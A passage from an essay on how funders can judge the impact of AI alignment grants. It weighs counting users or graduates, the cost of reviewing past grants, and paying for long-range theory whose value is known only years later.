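For tools and training programmes, the funder can count users or graduates, but the count doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. If 30 people finish a course and ten of them get jobs in alignment, perhaps eight would have got such jobs anyway. The funder can ask them later, though they may be too polite to say the programme made no difference. Tools raise a further difficulty, because anyone can use them. If Osei's probe also helps companies make their models more capable, it will have more users, and a funder that pays by the number of users will pay more for it. Such a funder would have paid a great deal for RLHF, which is widely used, whatever its effect on safety.

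Checking the results of grants afterwards can be inexpensive. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Preparing a REF-quality case study for each one would have used more than a fifth of the money. But if a simple review takes about four hours per grant, as in Nuño Sempere's exercise with six judges, one person could review all 820 in about two years. Reviewing a random sample of 100 would take ten or eleven weeks, and unlike case studies chosen by the grantees, the sample would include failures.

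None of the designs gives a funder much reliable information about the impact of long-range theory. Suppose a theoretical project also costs $50,000 but has a 5% chance of proving useful, and nobody will know for ten years. The investors from the previous example would need a payment of $6.2 million if it succeeded. A funder could pay sooner by asking experts whether the theory looks promising, but theorists would then be paid on a forecast again and have the usual reasons to make their work sound important.

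The main advantage of a grant for theory is that the researcher can admit she has reached a dead end and still keep the money. That is why the table gives grants with a later check a medium rating for sincerity. The rating would fall if the funder refused to renew grants after every dead end. A reviewer can find out within months whether the researcher's proofs are correct and whether she has explained her failures clearly enough for others to avoid them. Whether anybody will need the theory depends on what kinds of AI system people build, and the reviewer may know little more about that than the researcher did when she applied.
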